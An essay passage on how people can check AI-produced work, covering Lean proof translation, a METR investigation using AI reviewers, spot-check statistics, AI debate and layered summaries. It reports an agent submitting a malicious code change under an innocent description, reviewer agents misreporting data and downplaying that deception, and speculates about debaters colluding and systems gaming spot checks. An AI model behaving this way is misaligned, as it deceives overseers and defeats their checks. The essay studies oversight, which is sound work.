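A checked theorem also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that this expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but when x is 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it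 could easily have concluded that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, which describe how a function changes, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

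This matters most to mathematicians who want to use the method on another problem. They can rely on the theorem, but no machine has checked the argument they are reading. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

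### Machine reviewers

Most fields have no proof checker, so the obvious solution is to have AI systems review the work. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, tried this when they investigated the behaviour of a large group of OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail how they did it and what went wrong.

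The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, one person would have needed 34 working years to read them, and many were several times longer than that. So the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, that is about 35 hours of reading, which three people could manage. Checking it was much harder, because short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without a lot of context. The agents' reports were also hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers had to take much of the analysis on trust.

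The researchers caught several mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a program and given the change an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another agent to look again, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

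METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written reports whose confidence matched the evidence much better. But it says people couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI. Better prompts helped somewhat. The researchers didn't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong, and it is no longer the strongest model, so a newer reviewer may do better.

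A reviewer's objection can also be hard to interpret. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the mathematical manuscripts, and it called one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". Because a stronger model produced that result, someone still has to find out whether the paper is wrong or Sol failed to follow it.

### Spot checks

When people can't check everything, they can check a sample. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports, of which 5%, or 50, are seriously wrong, and a reader has time to check 20 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad report is about:

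1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The reader will probably learn that there are errors. But the sample contains only one bad report on average, so after the reader corrects it, 49 other bad reports remain uncorrected.

If all 20 reports are fine, which happens about 36% of the time, the reader still can't be very confident in the rest, because a clean sample of 20 wouldn't be especially surprising even if nearly 14% of the reports were wrong. If just one of the 1,000 reports is disastrous, the reader has only a 2% chance of picking it.

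These figures assume that the reader recognises every serious error in the reports they check. A reader who misses half of those errors has a 40% chance of finding at least one, rather than 64%. The reader also has to choose the sample in a way the system can't predict. Otherwise, the system could take more care over the reports that are likely to be checked.

A machine reviewer can help the reader decide which reports to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are bad, and the reviewer flags 80% of the bad reports and 10% of the good ones. It will flag 135 reports, 40 of which are bad. A reader who checks 20 of the flagged reports will find about six bad ones, instead of the one they would expect to find by picking 20 at random, but will still miss about 44. Even checking all 135 would miss the ten bad reports that the reviewer didn't flag.

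Spot checks are much more useful when errors have a common cause. If the one bad report used the wrong units because of a faulty instruction, a developer can correct the instruction and rerun all 1,000 reports, which is far cheaper than asking 1,000 people to redo their work. This doesn't work when the 50 reports are wrong for 50 different reasons, because correcting one leaves the other 49 wrong.

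### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each tries to expose flaws in the other's case, so the judge only has to examine the points they disagree about.

Suppose the systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of the numbers. Each system states a total for the first half and a total for the second. They must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can look it up.

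This works because an error in the total has to come from an error in one or more of the parts. It also assumes one system can find the error and has an incentive to point it out. Two copies of the same model may both miss the same error, or they may cooperate with each other instead of with the judge. The judge must also be able to settle the final point, which is easy for a number on a page but not for a claim about how a drug affects the liver.

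Some arguments also can't be judged one piece at a time. A historian may believe a conclusion because of 200 pieces of evidence, none of which would persuade anyone by itself. An AI system that criticizes each piece separately can make a sound conclusion look baseless. It may also raise, in one sentence, a misleading objection that takes ten pages to answer.

### Summaries

Most people who use an AI system's work will read a summary of it. A summary can be accurate and still leave out what a particular reader needs. Suppose a drug helps 900 of 1,000 patients and harms 20, all of whom were taking the same blood-pressure medicine. A summary that reports only the 90% success rate is accurate but could lead a doctor to harm a patient who takes that medicine.

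The writer of a summary has to guess which details will matter, and the reader can't ask about a detail they don't know exists. Links to the original work are more help to a reader who already suspects something was left out than to one who has no reason to look.

Large teams of agents make this worse because they summarise in layers. METR's analysis agents often managed trees of other agents, each reporting to the one above. If each layer keeps 90% of the important details, about 73% remain after three layers. People can reduce the loss by asking for separate summaries for different purposes, such as one for doctors and one for patients, but they then have more to read.

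### Keeping the final judgement

As a result, people may insist on making the final judgement, and so set the pace. The software company's figures suggest how much that would slow the work. For every 100 pull requests it had handled before, the company was handling 310 by April 2026, and its reviewers were commenting on about 65 of them. If it had insisted on comments for 39% of pull requests, as in early 2025, it could have handled only about 167. Most of the growth in output would have disappeared, unless the reviewers had found time to comment on more.

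The other possibility is that people come to rely on conclusions they can't retrace. The company moved a long way toward this within a year. It could keep to its target by letting more changes through without human review, so it didn't have to decide that review was unnecessary.

Relying on such conclusions is sometimes reasonable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. A software company can usually reverse a bad change the same afternoon. The risk is much greater when a mistake stays hidden for years or can't be undone, as with a motorway or a treatment whose side effects appear late. It then makes sense to let people slow the process down.

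The choice also affects whether AI helps people understand complex problems or only solves them. Mathematicians found further uses for the proof about primitive sets because they could follow the idea behind it. A correct proof that nobody can follow settles one question but gives people much less to build on.

Checking such work takes years of training, much of which involves doing the kind of work that AI now does faster. The specialists checking the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis raised this problem in an open letter to other researchers. They asked how their field should support students while its methods change so quickly, and how it should credit the people who check and explain what AI systems find.
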